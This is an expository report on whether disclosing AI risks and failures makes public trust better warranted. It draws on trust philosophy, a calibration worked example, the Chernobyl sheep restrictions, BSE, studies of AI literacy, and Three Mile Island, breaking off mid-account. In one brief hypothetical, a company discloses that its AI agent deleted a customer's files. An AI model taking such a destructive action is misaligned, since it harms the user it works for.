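# Does disclosing AI risks and failures raise or lower warranted public trust?

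## What warranted trust is, and what disclosure is supposed to do for it

Disclosure means telling people outside the responsible organisation about a risk, limitation or failure, by choice or because the law requires it. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) disclose through model cards, which are standard documents on how well a model performs and where it falls short. They also show users warnings and report incidents, meaning events in which a system caused harm, nearly caused it, or acted outside the limits its operators had set.

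AI companies, regulators and researchers often defend this openness by saying that it gives the public the right amount of trust. On this view, people who know how AI systems work and how they fail will trust them about as far as the evidence supports, avoiding both complacency (too much trust) and unwarranted fear (too little). In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review of psychological research, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) recommend that regulation make developers acknowledge the limits of their systems, and say that this information should foster an appropriate level of trust.

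That assumption about how ordinary people respond to bad news may be wrong. Readers may not understand what a company tells them, may understand it but overreact, or may be so reassured by the company's candour that they never take in the content. The assumption is also close to the deficit model, which holds that people distrust a technology because they lack knowledge about it, and that information will therefore raise their trust. Under the assumption about AI, though, disclosure should only make trust match what is warranted.

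### Trust, trustworthiness and warrant

Trust is a willingness to rely on a person, organisation or system whose failure could harm you. Researchers who study trust in AI commonly start from John Lee and Katrina See, who in 2004 described trust in automation as the attitude that an agent will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you are vulnerable. Trustworthiness is how honest, competent and reliable the trusted party actually is. Everett and colleagues point out that engineers can build a safe system but cannot build trust into it, because trust is an impression that people form for themselves, often from slight cues.

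Some philosophers argue that people can only rely on software, as they rely on a chair, because trust requires a party with motives and good will. The question in this report still applies if they are right. The people who run a company have motives, so trust in the full sense can apply to the company, and "reliance" can replace "trust" when discussing the system itself.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) argues in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, a set of excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, that the goal is for adults to place trust with good judgement, not simply to trust more. Small children and the customers of snake-oil merchants trust blindly. Trusting with good judgement requires information about the claim and about whoever is making it.

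*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) defines warranted trust more exactly, by its cause. A user's trust in a system is warranted if the system's trustworthiness produces it, so that a change in the system's real ability to do its job would change the user's trust. Suppose someone trusts a program because it has a handsome interface. Well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models, so the interface is a fairly good clue. But this user's trust would stay the same if the developer quietly made the model worse and left the interface alone, so it is unwarranted even when the program gets everything right.

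Under this definition, researchers can test how much trust is warranted by measuring trust, changing the system's trustworthiness, and measuring trust again. They can change its trustworthiness by handicapping the system or replacing it with an oracle. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

Nobody can run that test on a company and the public, because no experimenter can make a developer careless and then measure whether public trust falls. Institutions therefore need a looser standard, under which trust is warranted if it rests on good evidence of trustworthiness and would fall if that evidence turned bad. A company is as trustworthy on the day it discloses a failure as it was the day before, but the disclosure changes the evidence other people have about it.

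Trust is calibrated when its level matches the trustworthiness of what is trusted. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), a review of the field, cites Lee and See for the idea that matching trust to a system's capabilities guards against trusting it too much or too little. Where a system's performance can be measured, researchers can also measure how far trust departs from it. For example, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues compared lay people's trust in an AI tool for classifying skin lesions with the tool's actual performance on the cases those people had seen (*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, 2026).

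Jacovi and Miller note that some writers use "warranted" and "calibrated" to mean the same thing, but trust can be one without the other. Someone who trusts a product because it has a handsome interface may have exactly the right level of trust for a bad reason, and will keep that trust after the product gets worse. Someone whose trust rises and falls with the evidence may still trust every product ten points too much.

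### Why average trust is a poor guide

Suppose two AI companies deserve trust ratings of 90 and 60 out of 100, and the public, knowing little about either, gives both 75. It rates the better company 15 points too low and the worse one 15 points too high, so the average error is 15. Both companies then publish a full account of their failures, and the public revises its ratings to 85 and 60. Average trust falls from 75 to 72.5, but the average error also falls, from 15 to (5 + 0) / 2 = 2.5. Disclosure can therefore lower public trust in AI companies overall while making it much more accurate.

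The two companies deserve an average trust level of 75, which is what the public gave them when it knew nothing. An analyst who compared only the averages would wrongly conclude that the public had started out perfectly calibrated and that disclosure had made its calibration worse.

In the reverse case, the weaker company publishes a long, beautifully designed safety report and the better company publishes a short, dry one. Public trust moves to 80 for the better company and 85 for the weaker one. Average trust rises to 82.5, but the average error also rises, to (10 + 25) / 2 = 17.5. The error can be even larger if only the better company discloses its failures and the public takes the other's silence for a clean record. Trust in the better company might then drop to 60 while trust in its rival stays at 75, for an average error of 22.5.

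| | Company that deserves 90 | Company that deserves 60 | Average trust | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any disclosure | 75 | 75 | 75 | 15 |
| Both give a full account | 85 | 60 | 72.5 | 2.5 |
| The weaker company has the more impressive report | 80 | 85 | 82.5 | 17.5 |
| Only the better company admits failures | 60 | 75 | 67.5 | 22.5 |

These numbers are invented, and no such score exists for how much trust a real company deserves. Researchers can count a narrow tool's correct answers, but to judge an institution they have to rely on investigations, accident records and documents that surface later. This evidence can often show whether the public trusted an institution too much or too little, but seldom by how much.

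### Honesty, safety and acceptance

Poll averages are also hard to interpret because respondents can take the question "do you trust AI?" in different ways. They may be thinking about whether the company tells the truth or whether its technology is safe, or they may be expressing acceptance, meaning a willingness to use the technology or approve of it.

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviews 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. It finds that researchers often use perception, attitude, acceptance and trust interchangeably, though the words mean different things. The average paper uses "trust" more than a hundred times, but only about a tenth of the papers focus specifically on it. Its meaning ranges from the reliability of a system to confidence in developers and institutions, so someone who says they trust a diagnostic tool may mean that they trust the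 hospital.

One disclosure can push these attitudes in opposite directions. If a company announces that its AI agent deleted a customer's files, a reader may think the company more honest, since it could have kept quiet, but the agent less safe. Whether the reader keeps using the agent depends on other things, such as how badly they need it and whether a rival product is better. A survey with a single question about trust would combine all these responses and quite possibly show no change.

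The right level also differs. Trust in a company's honesty should follow its record of telling the truth, and trust in its system's safety should follow how often and how badly the system fails. Acceptance has no such benchmark, because it depends on what people want as well as on what is true. Everett and colleagues give the example of an AI that teaches and marks as well as a human teacher. A school could believe this and still reasonably prefer the human. So a fall in acceptance after a disclosure does not by itself show unwarranted fear.

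What people tell pollsters may also differ from what they do. O'Neill observed that the British public said they distrusted hospital consultants, yet got cross when their operations were delayed. She argues that conduct is better evidence than polls when people have an alternative. For example, people who really distrust tap water buy bottled water. Going along with something proves very little when people have no alternative. Everett and colleagues report a similar gap in a cross-cultural study of AI moral advisers. People said they trusted the AI advisers less than human ones, yet shifted their judgements about as much on advice from either.

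Most of the available data records what people say rather than what they do. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), an overview from the Centre for the Governance of AI, draws on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies. The vast majority of the questions ask what people know or believe rather than what they feel or do. The overview also warns that answers depend heavily on wording and that the field makes too little use of validated measures. A shift of a few points in one poll after one announcement therefore deserves little weight.

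### O'Neill: openness helps only if someone can check

Philosophers have given two different reasons to doubt that disclosure ought to work, even with perfect measurement. O'Neill argues that trust and openness are less closely connected in ordinary life than reformers suppose. Close relatives trust one another without disclosing everything about their finances and love affairs, and patients have told their doctors things in confidence. "Deception is the real enemy of trust", in her view, and secrecy damages trust only when it serves deception.

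Openness does not reliably reduce deception and, O'Neill thinks, can increase it. People who know that every word will become public have a reason to soften or obscure the truth. Head teachers write bland references, and organisations put out evasive statements that technically answer the question. Readers receive a large amount of unsorted material, which doesn't help them unless they already trust whoever sorts it for them.

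O'Neill instead proposes giving people information they can trace to a particular source and check. She models this on informed consent, which requires that a patient considering an operation understand what the surgeon proposes, be able to test some of it, and be free to refuse. Adding sources is no substitute for checking, just as a second copy of a newspaper doesn't support the first. When the matter is too technical for most people to check, as is usual with large institutions, she proposes "intelligent accountability". Those who must answer for their work explain its successes and failures to people with the time and experience to assess the evidence. These assessors then report to the public, which relies on their independent and informed judgement.

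One part of O'Neill's case is weak. She says that trust has apparently receded in the very years in which transparency advanced, but this is hard to reconcile with her long argument in the same lectures that polls are poor evidence of any decline in trust. Even if trust did decline, the decline might have been warranted. Her argument about checking doesn't depend on this history, though. If it is right, we should find that disclosure improves calibration where someone competent can verify it, and does little good, or some harm, where nobody can.

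### John: openness can destroy trust that was deserved

O'Neill worries about information that people cannot use. In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, the philosopher Stephen John (2018) worries that true information can lead people to withdraw trust they were right to give.

*Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication* (Figdor, 2023) sets out the argument's two premises. Lay people who believe what a scientific body tells them act as though they accept both. The epistemological premise is that one should accept a claim if it meets scientific standards. The sociological premise is that scientific institutions work well enough that, when they make a claim, the best explanation is that it meets those standards. People who dismiss astrology reject the astrological version of the epistemological premise, because even if astrologers follow their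 field's standards faithfully, those standards are no guide to what is true. Climate sceptics usually reject the sociological premise. They agree that sound science deserves belief but doubt that climate scientists are producing it.

Lay people judge whether an institution is working well by comparing what they see of it with their picture of how it should look. John holds that the common picture of science is false. For instance, many people suppose that a good scientist is never dogmatic, but a new theory often needs stubborn defenders until the evidence comes in. People with the false picture who are shown real scientific practice will see misconduct where there is none, so openness destroys their warranted but fragile trust.

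John's example is the "Climategate" affair of 2009, in which emails between climate scientists became public just before an international summit. One email mentioned a colleague's "trick" and a wish to "hide the decline". In another, a scientist vowed to keep two papers out of the next report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The director of the research unit involved later conceded that the emails "do not read well". Moore (2018) counts eight separate investigations and says in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust* that, on closer inspection, the emails showed nothing like corruption or fraud. The affair would correspond to the better company's fall from 75 to 60 in the two-company example.

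John concludes that scientists have no basic duty to be open, sincere or honest. Figdor reports that he still keeps honesty as the default and grants that openness might, over the long term, teach the public a better picture of science. But he allows speech that "well-leads", the benevolent counterpart of misleading. For example, a shepherd who sees one wolf shouts that a pack is coming, because the villagers would not get out of bed for one. They come to believe, correctly, that the sheep are in danger. John's rule forbids only "wishful speaking", in which experts assert poorly established claims for some purpose other than knowledge.

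Hyde (2025), in *Lying increases trust in science*, develops a similar worry into a paradox. Trust in science is thought to require transparency, yet transparency raises trust only when the news is good and lowers it when the news is bad. The surest way to raise trust would then be to have only good news to report, and to lie if necessary. Hyde finds this alarming and would rather correct the public's belief that science is infallible. But much of the paradox comes from measuring how much trust people have rather than whether it is warranted. If people start out believing that science is infallible, they trust it too much, and some of the drop in trust after bad news is a correction.

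### How well John's argument holds up

Moore raises practical objections to well-leading. It fails if its audience learns how it works, so it depends on concealment, and when the concealment fails the experts look worse than if they had been open from the start. It also works only on people who already trust the speaker, so it can't help an institution that is distrusted from the start. Technology companies are close to that position. Dreksler and colleagues found low to middling trust in these companies' ability to govern themselves, though the evidence came mostly from North America and Europe.

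Moore's more interesting reply is that people follow the judgement of trust proxies, such as a parliamentary committee, a newspaper or a campaign group, whereas John imagines each citizen reading the emails alone. During the AIDS epidemic, the activist organisation ACT UP learned enough about clinical trials to scrutinise them on behalf of those affected, and its criticism may have improved the research. On this account, distrust is useful because it drives people to build safeguards that make experts more trustworthy, an effect John's argument leaves out.

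Figdor offers another explanation of why trust in science is fragile. Audiences can now choose among many competing sources, so a scientific body has to earn the priority it once had by default, and openness is one way to earn it. Figdor also argues that John's own rule counts against him. If wishful speaking is wrong because it manipulates people's beliefs for some further purpose, then inventing a pack of wolves, as the shepherd does, is wrong for the same reason.

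Intemann (2024), in *Value transparency and promoting warranted trust in science communication*, concedes more to the sceptics. Intemann argues that trust in experts is warranted when people have good reason to think them competent, reliable in their methods, honest and well-intentioned. Disclosure alone may not give them such a reason. For example, a note that an author has a financial conflict of interest alerts readers to possible bias but doesn't help them tell whether it affected the results. Intemann would therefore limit the duty to disclose. Experts should be open about the value judgements that could matter to their audience's decisions, just as doctors must tell the truth about a disease without reciting everything they know about it. The sceptics' objections show that openness is not enough for warranted trust, but not that abandoning it would work better.

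Climategate supports John's argument less than it first appears to. The scientists did not choose to publish the emails, and one email discussed a way around freedom-of-information requests. Some of the public's suspicion was therefore a response to real evasiveness, so the affair is a poor test of how voluntary openness affects trust.

The mechanism John describes is still credible and easy to imagine for AI. If the public believes that a safe company has no incidents, then the company that searches hardest for failures and reports the most of them will look the most dangerous. But John's remedy of withholding information does not carry over to AI companies, because his argument starts from experts who deserve trust. A company that withholds an incident because the public would misread it is judging its own case and has a financial interest in the outcome. Outsiders cannot tell whether its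 silence protects deserved trust in a careful company or complacency about a careless one.

Moore's proxies and O'Neill's assessors come to much the same thing, a competent party between the institution and the public. How often the public's picture is false, and how fast such a party can correct it, are questions for evidence. Any real disclosure can be examined by asking three things:

1. Who disclosed what? The company's own early admission, a regulator's finding and a leak may carry the same facts and give the public different grounds for judging the company's honesty.
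2. What happened to trust? The answer has to separate trust in the discloser's honesty from trust in the technology's safety, and both from acceptance.
3. Did trust move towards what the evidence justified? Answering this takes evidence about the facts that does not come only from the party whose trustworthiness is in doubt.

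## British official reassurance after Chernobyl and during the BSE crisis

Twice in the 1980s and 1990s, British officials told the public that something was safe, or soon would be, and later had to retract the claim. The first case involved sheep that grazed on hillsides contaminated by the Chernobyl reactor accident of April 1986, and the second involved beef from herds with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease"). Both times, officials treated the public as lacking knowledge and needing a firm answer, and gave one with more confidence than the evidence allowed.

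### A three-week forecast

In May 1986 thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl cloud onto upland Britain. Scientists and political leaders dismissed the effects as negligible. On 20 June the government suddenly banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in several areas, including Cumbria in north-west England. Scientists were confident that the ban would last about three weeks, until caesium levels in the lambs fell below the limit. Few hill lambs are ready for sale before late August, so farmers could tolerate a short ban. In July the government extended it indefinitely.

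Brian Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), which draws on long interviews with Cumbrian hill farmers, traces the mistake to a wrong assumption about soil. The scientists' model came from observations of alkaline clay. Caesium binds chemically to clay, so plant roots cannot take it up, and a lamb eats contaminated grass only until the first deposit has washed into the ground. But the uplands have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile, so roots kept drawing it back into the grass that the sheep ate. Scientists had studied how upland peat erodes and how deep material sinks into it, but not the chemical mobility of caesium in it, and they took about two years to recognise the error. Some ecologists later told Wynne that they had known about the problem and had warned the government at the time.

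The restrictions at first covered 9,800 UK holdings and more than four million sheep, according to the Food Standards Agency, though Wynne puts the number at over four thousand farms. Most holdings were free of them within a few years. Northern Ireland lifted its controls in 2000 and Scotland in 2010, according to a statement by the Welsh health minister, Griffiths (2012). The remaining 327 farms in north Wales and eight in Cumbria could not move sheep without monitoring until 1 June 2012. For these farms, about 3 per cent of the 9,800 holdings, restrictions forecast to last three weeks lasted nearly 26 years.

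Hill farmers who believed the scientists lost money. The government let them sell marked lambs that were above the caesium limit, but the price of marked sheep collapsed. Lowland farmers bought them cheaply, let the caesium clear on cleaner grass and sold them at a profit. Scientists advised the hill farmers to keep their lambs, saying that caesium levels would soon fall. Many who waited ran short of grazing and then found that they had lost their compensation because they had not sold within the prescribed period.

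### How the farmers judged the experts

Hill farmers could not test the experts' claims about caesium chemistry, but they knew enough about sheep to judge what the same experts said about them. One official expected caesium levels to fall once the sheep were on imported feed such as straw, but the farmers had never known a sheep to eat straw. Other experts advised keeping lambs longer on the cleaner valley grass, which is so scarce that one farmer said it would be "reduced to a desert in days". Scientists also fenced sheep into small plots to test whether bentonite, a mineral, might bind the caesium. The farmers warned that sheep used to open hills would lose condition when fenced in and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored the warning, and later quietly abandoned the trials for the reason the farmers had given.

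The scientists' ignorance of hill farming was relevant to whether their forecast would be right, because the forecast depended on how sheep graze and what they graze on. Judging experts by their performance on a neighbouring subject is still an imperfect method, since someone can know a great deal about radiation and nothing about sheep. Wynne writes that the farmers also considered whether predictions came true, whether scientists took account of what other people knew, whether they admitted mistakes, and whom they worked for. These are reasonable tests of competence and honesty, so distrust of experts who fail them is warranted.

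The farmers also saw how much judgement went into the measurements. One described a day when 13 or 14 sheep failed the radiation test, and the monitor got the number down to three by testing them again. Readings depended on holding a counter steady against an animal that jumps about, and they varied over short distances on the same farm. Officials did not mention any of this variability in their statements. Hill farmers live with bad weather, uncertain prices and difficult animals, so an admission of doubt would not have shocked them. A representative of their union told Wynne, "When a scientist says he doesn't know, perhaps there's hope for the future!"

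Farmers were most suspicious about where the caesium came from. The hills that stayed under restriction formed a crescent close to Sellafield, a nuclear reprocessing plant formerly called Windscale. A reactor there caught fire in 1957 and spread caesium and iodine over much the same area, and the authorities kept much about the fire secret. When Wynne's team asked farmers why they doubted the scientists in the 1980s, many brought up the 1957 fire.

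The scientists replied that they could identify Chernobyl caesium by comparing the radiation from caesium-137 and caesium-134. The ratio is about two to one in fresh reactor fuel, but about ten to one in older material from Sellafield, because caesium-134 decays much faster. For at least a year, official scientists said this difference clearly showed that the plant was not the source. They later admitted that only about half of the caesium on the hills had come from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

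The farmers were partly right, and their distrust began with good evidence, but it went further than that evidence supported. They accused the scientists of having known all along how long the contamination would last, and also of being too arrogant to notice their own ignorance. Wynne grants that these accusations contradict each other if taken literally, and reads them as ways of defending a threatened identity. That may well explain why the farmers held both, but it doesn't make both accurate.

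### Would admitting uncertainty have helped?

Wynne's interviews are good evidence that false certainty is what damaged farmers' trust. Farmers cited the failed forecasts as their reason for doubting the isotope fingerprint, and they resented the experts' failure to admit the error more than the error itself. One said the experts would have done better "to keep their traps shut and wait".

A more modest forecast would probably have damaged farmers' trust less when it failed. Suppose the scientists had said that levels would fall in three weeks if the hills behaved like lowland clay, and that nobody had yet measured caesium uptake on peat. When levels stayed high, farmers would have learned that peat behaves differently from clay, rather than that the scientists had claimed more than they knew. Farmers deciding whether to sell in August could also have planned for the possibility that the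 ban would last.

Still, the study can't show how much trust candour would have preserved. Wynne has no trust scores and no comparison group of farmers who heard a more cautious forecast. Thirty years of secrecy at Sellafield had also already given these farmers reasons for doubt. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a sceptical Times Higher Education review of a book seemingly modelled on Wynne's study, points out that the researchers interviewed local people after an environmental problem had arisen, and calls the suspicion they found "hardly surprising".

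Wynne also doubts that the farmers had trusted the authorities before Chernobyl. In 1957 they poured away contaminated milk without open hostility, and in 1977 they largely kept out of a public inquiry into expanding the Sellafield plant. Many had relatives and neighbours who worked there, and they kept their doubts private, refusing to voice them even to journalists, so from outside they seemed confident in the authorities. An opinion survey could have recorded them as "don't knows". If Wynne is right, part of the apparent collapse of trust in 1986 was existing distrust that people now had a reason to express. Any before-and-after comparison has the same problem if the only evidence of earlier trust is that people didn't complain.

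### "It is safe to eat beef"

Vets identified BSE in British cattle in 1986. It spread through cattle feed containing protein from other animals, and for ten years nobody knew whether it could infect people. The government took precautions in case it could, while telling the public that beef was safe. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, publicly fed his four-year-old daughter a beefburger to calm public alarm, as the BBC recalled in its coverage of the later inquiry.

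The public message about BSE stayed the same even as the scientific assessment changed. A case in a cat led scientists to take the threat to humans much more seriously. By September 1994, according to Times Higher Education's *Following that Whitehall herd instinct*, new findings had significantly altered their view of the risk, and at least some of the people responsible for public statements knew of the possible danger. Yet whenever concern flared up, the public heard again that there was no evidence that BSE could pass to humans and that beef was safe to eat. On 20 March 1996, the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told the House of Commons that a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, had appeared and that BSE was its probable cause.

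A public inquiry under the judge Lord Phillips reported in October 2000, when over 80 people had died or were thought to be dying, most of them young. The BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) concluded that the government "did not lie to the public about BSE". It found that the government believed the risk to humans was remote and was preoccupied with preventing "an alarmist over-reaction". But the inquiry judged the campaign of reassurance a mistake, and found that the public felt betrayed when it learned the truth.

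People can feel betrayed by officials who did not lie. The refrain "There is no evidence that BSE is transmissible to humans" may have been an accurate description of the research for years, but early research on a disease that takes years to appear could hardly have found much. The other refrain, "It is safe to eat beef," did not follow from it. A listener who heard both would reasonably conclude that scientists had looked hard for a danger and ruled it out. O'Neill's point that deception damages trust more than secrecy does fits this case only if deception includes sincere people leaving a false impression that they had the means to correct.

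Reassurance also made the precautions less effective. The inquiry found that many officials believed BSE posed no threat to human life, and that this belief affected how rigorously they carried out measures to protect human health. Nobody had told the people who implemented and enforced those measures that human lives might depend on them. Telling them would have reduced the risk, because people follow a rule more carefully when they think it might prevent a fatal disease.

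A good deal of public worry was reasonable in 1996, because nobody knew how many more people were incubating the disease. But some 80 deaths in a country of nearly 60 million is a small risk for any one person, and someone who concluded then that having eaten hamburgers meant they would die of the disease was too afraid. Losing trust in official statements about food was reasonable whatever the death toll turned out to be, because the assessment of the risk had changed and officials had not told the public.

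The size of that loss is harder to establish. The inquiry calls confidence in government pronouncements about risk "a further casualty of BSE", but gives no poll figures in its key conclusions. Measuring the loss properly would require asking comparable samples the same question before and after 20 March 1996, and separating belief in what ministers said about food from the general unpopularity of a government near the end of its time in office.

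### Did the Food Standards Agency rebuild trust?

According to the Health Foundation's summary, the inquiry recommended that government take reasonable precautions and be open about risks to humans even when they seem unlikely. Ministers welcomed the report in a statement to the House of Lords (Hansard, 2000). They had already set up the Food Standards Agency, which opened in 2000 and took over food safety from the agriculture ministry. The inquiry had found that the ministry did not have a policy of favouring producers over consumers, but the ministry had been responsible for both, and consumers had little way to tell whose interests it put first. The new agency's board meets in public and publishes its advice.

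The agency also took over the controls on sheep farms affected by Chernobyl. In March 2012 it published a board paper showing how many farms had originally been restricted and how many still were. The paper proposed that the board agree to let the remaining farms move sheep without monitoring from a stated date, and recommend that ministers revoke the legal orders behind the controls. Outsiders could see and challenge this proposal, whereas farmers in 1986 had received only the conclusion and could not discover that the forecast assumed the wrong type of soil.

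This shows that official practice changed, but not that trust recovered. The agency did not exist before or during the crisis, so its trust ratings alone cannot show a recovery. A high rating in later years could reflect its openness, but it could also reflect fading memories, a decline in the disease, or the fact that a new agency had no part in the old mistakes. To isolate the effect of openness, researchers would need a long-running survey question about trust in official food advice, and a comparison with an area of government that had lost trust and stayed closed. To tell whether the trust was warranted, they would need to see whether it fell when the agency got something wrong.

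### The deficit model and its critics

Critics of the deficit model, which blames public distrust on a lack of knowledge, rely heavily on cases like these. Wynne found the model behind the Royal Society's 1985 report on public understanding of science and behind scientists' complaints that the public could not absorb "correct" messages about risk. The critics reply that when people judge information, they also consider how the speaker has behaved before, whether the speaker listens, and whether the advice fits what they know from experience.

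Cumbria supports the critics because it was mostly the experts who lacked knowledge. The scientists did not know how peat behaves or how hill farms work. BSE also supports the critics, but there the public lacked knowledge about the risk from beef because officials had assumed it could not handle the truth. Officials who believe the public is ignorant and excitable can therefore cause the ignorance they assume.

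Two cases cannot show how knowledge and approval are related in general. The most thorough attempt to find out was a meta-analysis, a study that pools many earlier data sets, by Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008), in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*. They took 193 national surveys from 40 countries, covering 1989 to 2004, and went back to the raw answers instead of relying on published results. Each survey included a short quiz (do lasers work by focusing sound waves?) and questions about attitudes, such as whether modern science does more harm than good. For each combination of quiz and attitude they estimated

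attitude = b₀ + b₁(knowledge) + b₂(gender) + b₃(age) + b₄(education) + error.

They then put the 499 resulting values of b₁ on a common scale and pooled them. The average was 0.08, which means that among people of the same age, gender and education, someone who scored one standard deviation higher on the quiz was only 0.08 standard deviations more favourable to science. A plain correlation of that size would account for less than 1 per cent of the variation in people's attitudes.

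The average hides large differences between subjects. Adding up the coefficients in the full model gives the following estimates:

| Knowledge of | Attitude to | Estimated coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| General science | Science in general | 0.14 |
| General science | Genetically modified food | 0.03 |
| General science | Environmental science | −0.03 |
| Biology and genetics | Genetically modified food | 0.07 |
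| Biology and genetics | Environmental science | 0.12 |

Textbook knowledge is practically unrelated to opinions about genetically modified food, but knowledge of genetics is somewhat related. Allum and colleagues take this to mean that knowledge matters more when it concerns what people are judging. The last row does not fit that explanation, and they call it strange.

The small positive link has held up well. In *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024) analysed a 2018 survey of 149,014 people in 144 countries and found that people who knew more about science viewed it more favourably in every country except Morocco. With controls, available for 124 of the countries, the coefficient was 0.158, close to the earlier 0.14. The measure of knowledge was crude, since one of its three questions asked only whether people had heard of vaccines. Knowledge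 may make people like science, but people who like science also learn more about it, and the study could not separate the two effects.

### Knowing less about AI and wanting it more

For AI the link may be reversed. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies in which people who scored lower on factual tests of AI knowledge, or countries with less AI expertise, were generally more willing to use AI. In four polls, between 64 and 74 per cent of respondents predicted the opposite. All 36 executives questioned at a European insurer said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

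People who knew less about AI were keener to use it even though they rated it less capable and less ethical, and feared it more. Tully and colleagues attribute their enthusiasm to a sense of magic. In their account, someone who doesn't know how a program can write a joke without having a sense of humour is awed by it, and so wants to use it. Consistent with this, people who knew more were keener than those who knew less to use AI for tasks that seem to need no distinctively human qualities.

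If the explanation is right, teaching people how AI works might lower their acceptance of it while improving their opinion of its abilities and ethics. Enthusiasm that comes from a sense of magic, like trust based on a handsome interface, would survive a decline in the system's quality. Losing it could therefore be an improvement, even though a deficit modeller would count the fall in use as a failure of education. Still, people who stop using a helpful tool once they understand it have not necessarily made a better decision.

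The finding still needs an independent replication. So far, *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) has reanalysed data from the one study that asked people how often they had actually used AI, which covered 401 American online workers and five kinds of tool. The reanalysis reproduced the overall result, that one standard deviation more knowledge went with about 0.18 points less use on a five-point scale. But nearly all of this difference came from image generators, productivity tools, design services and health apps, which most participants had never used. For each standard deviation of extra knowledge, the odds of having used such a tool at all in the previous six months were about a third lower. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, the link was small and not statistically significant with one set of control variables, but significant with the set that Tully and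 colleagues had used.

So this study does not fully support the broad claim that ignorance makes people receptive to AI. It found only that people who knew less had tried more kinds of unfamiliar product. Other research suggests that greater knowledge can go with lower approval. In *Why (not) use AI?* (2025), people who understood AI ethics better found proposed uses of AI slightly less acceptable, both at work and in private life.

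### What a weak link leaves open

The surveys do not show that giving people information is pointless, because they compare people who know different amounts and do not measure what happens when someone learns something new. Experiments that provide information are the better test, and Sturgis and colleagues describe the experimental evidence that education can remove scepticism as mixed at best. Experiments on vaccine side effects, for instance, can measure understanding and willingness to be vaccinated separately.

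The quizzes also test the wrong knowledge. Someone deciding whether to eat beef in 1994 needed to know that a cat had caught a similar disease and that scientists had become more worried, not that lasers use light. A survey that finds textbook knowledge and attitudes nearly unrelated is therefore weak evidence about whether people would have used those facts sensibly.

A coefficient near zero can also hide real effects. Allum and colleagues cite a British study of agricultural biotechnology in which the best-informed people included the technology's strongest supporters and opponents. Information may help people work out what follows from their own values, which differ. If it makes half of them more favorable and half less favorable, the average can stay the same.

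Above all, information should be judged by whether it helps people make decisions, not by whether it wins their approval. A Cumbrian farmer who had known about the peat could have sold lambs in time, and might have liked the nuclear industry even less. Critics of the deficit model are right that facts do not reliably produce approval, but a company or government that stopped explaining for that reason would repeat the model's mistake of valuing information only for the support it brings.

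People also face some risks that they cannot discover from experience. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, gave 960 Americans scenarios in which an imaginary chatbot went wrong. Participants were widely aware of failures that show up in a system's answers, such as invented facts, but often unaware of failures in its design, such as a developer's misuse of data. The Cumbrian farmers noticed the scientists' mistakes because they knew sheep. Users can likewise notice when a chatbot invents a country, but they can't see how its developer collected the data unless someone tells them.

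## Three Mile Island, Fukushima and how people judge accidents

People living near a nuclear plant can't see what is happening in its reactor, so in an accident they depend on what the operator and the authorities tell them. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, the control room staff didn't know what was happening either. Just after 4 a.m. a valve that relieves pressure in the cooling system opened and then stuck. A light on the control panel showed only that power to the valve had gone off, but the staff took this to mean that the valve had closed. They had been trained to fear too much water in the system, so they cut back the emergency cooling while the reactor was losing water. According to *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, by the President's Commission, the valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, and by 6:48 a.m. as much as two-thirds of the core was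 uncovered.

### What people heard at Three Mile Island

The plant's operator, Metropolitan Edison (Met Ed), declared a general emergency at 7:24 a.m. The plant defined this as an incident that could have serious radiological consequences for the public. About an hour later, a local radio journalist asked the company what the term meant. Its manager of communications services called it a "red-tape" type of thing and said that the public was in no danger. The journalist toned the story down to avoid alarming listeners.

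Around 11 a.m. a man at Met Ed's head office assured Robert Reid, the mayor of nearby Middletown, that no radioactive particles had escaped. Reid then heard on his car radio that they had. At 4 p.m. the same man called him to correct himself.

Pennsylvania's lieutenant governor, William Scranton, told reporters that morning that everything was under control and that monitoring had found no increase in normal radiation levels. At the same press conference, a state nuclear engineer said that Met Ed staff had just detected a little radioactive iodine. A more sensitive analysis later found none, so this alarming report was mistaken. Some company executives were acknowledging radiation beyond the site while junior press officers were still denying it. When Scranton asked a Met Ed vice president why he had not told reporters about certain releases, the vice president replied, "it didn't come up".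 By 4:30 p.m. Scranton was telling reporters that the situation was "more complex than the company first led us to believe".

Advice about leaving was no clearer. That evening the mayor of Goldsboro, a village across the river, went door to door with the borough council. When residents asked whether they should leave, he told them to decide for themselves and said the council dared not tell anyone to go. Two days later, federal officials mistook a high reading taken directly above the plant for an off-site one and recommended an evacuation. Governor Richard Thornburgh first told people within ten miles to stay indoors, then advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. Roughly 140,000 people left, far more than the advice covered. According to a later account in The Washington Post, the chairman of the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) said that he and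 the governor were "like a couple of blind men staggering around making decisions".

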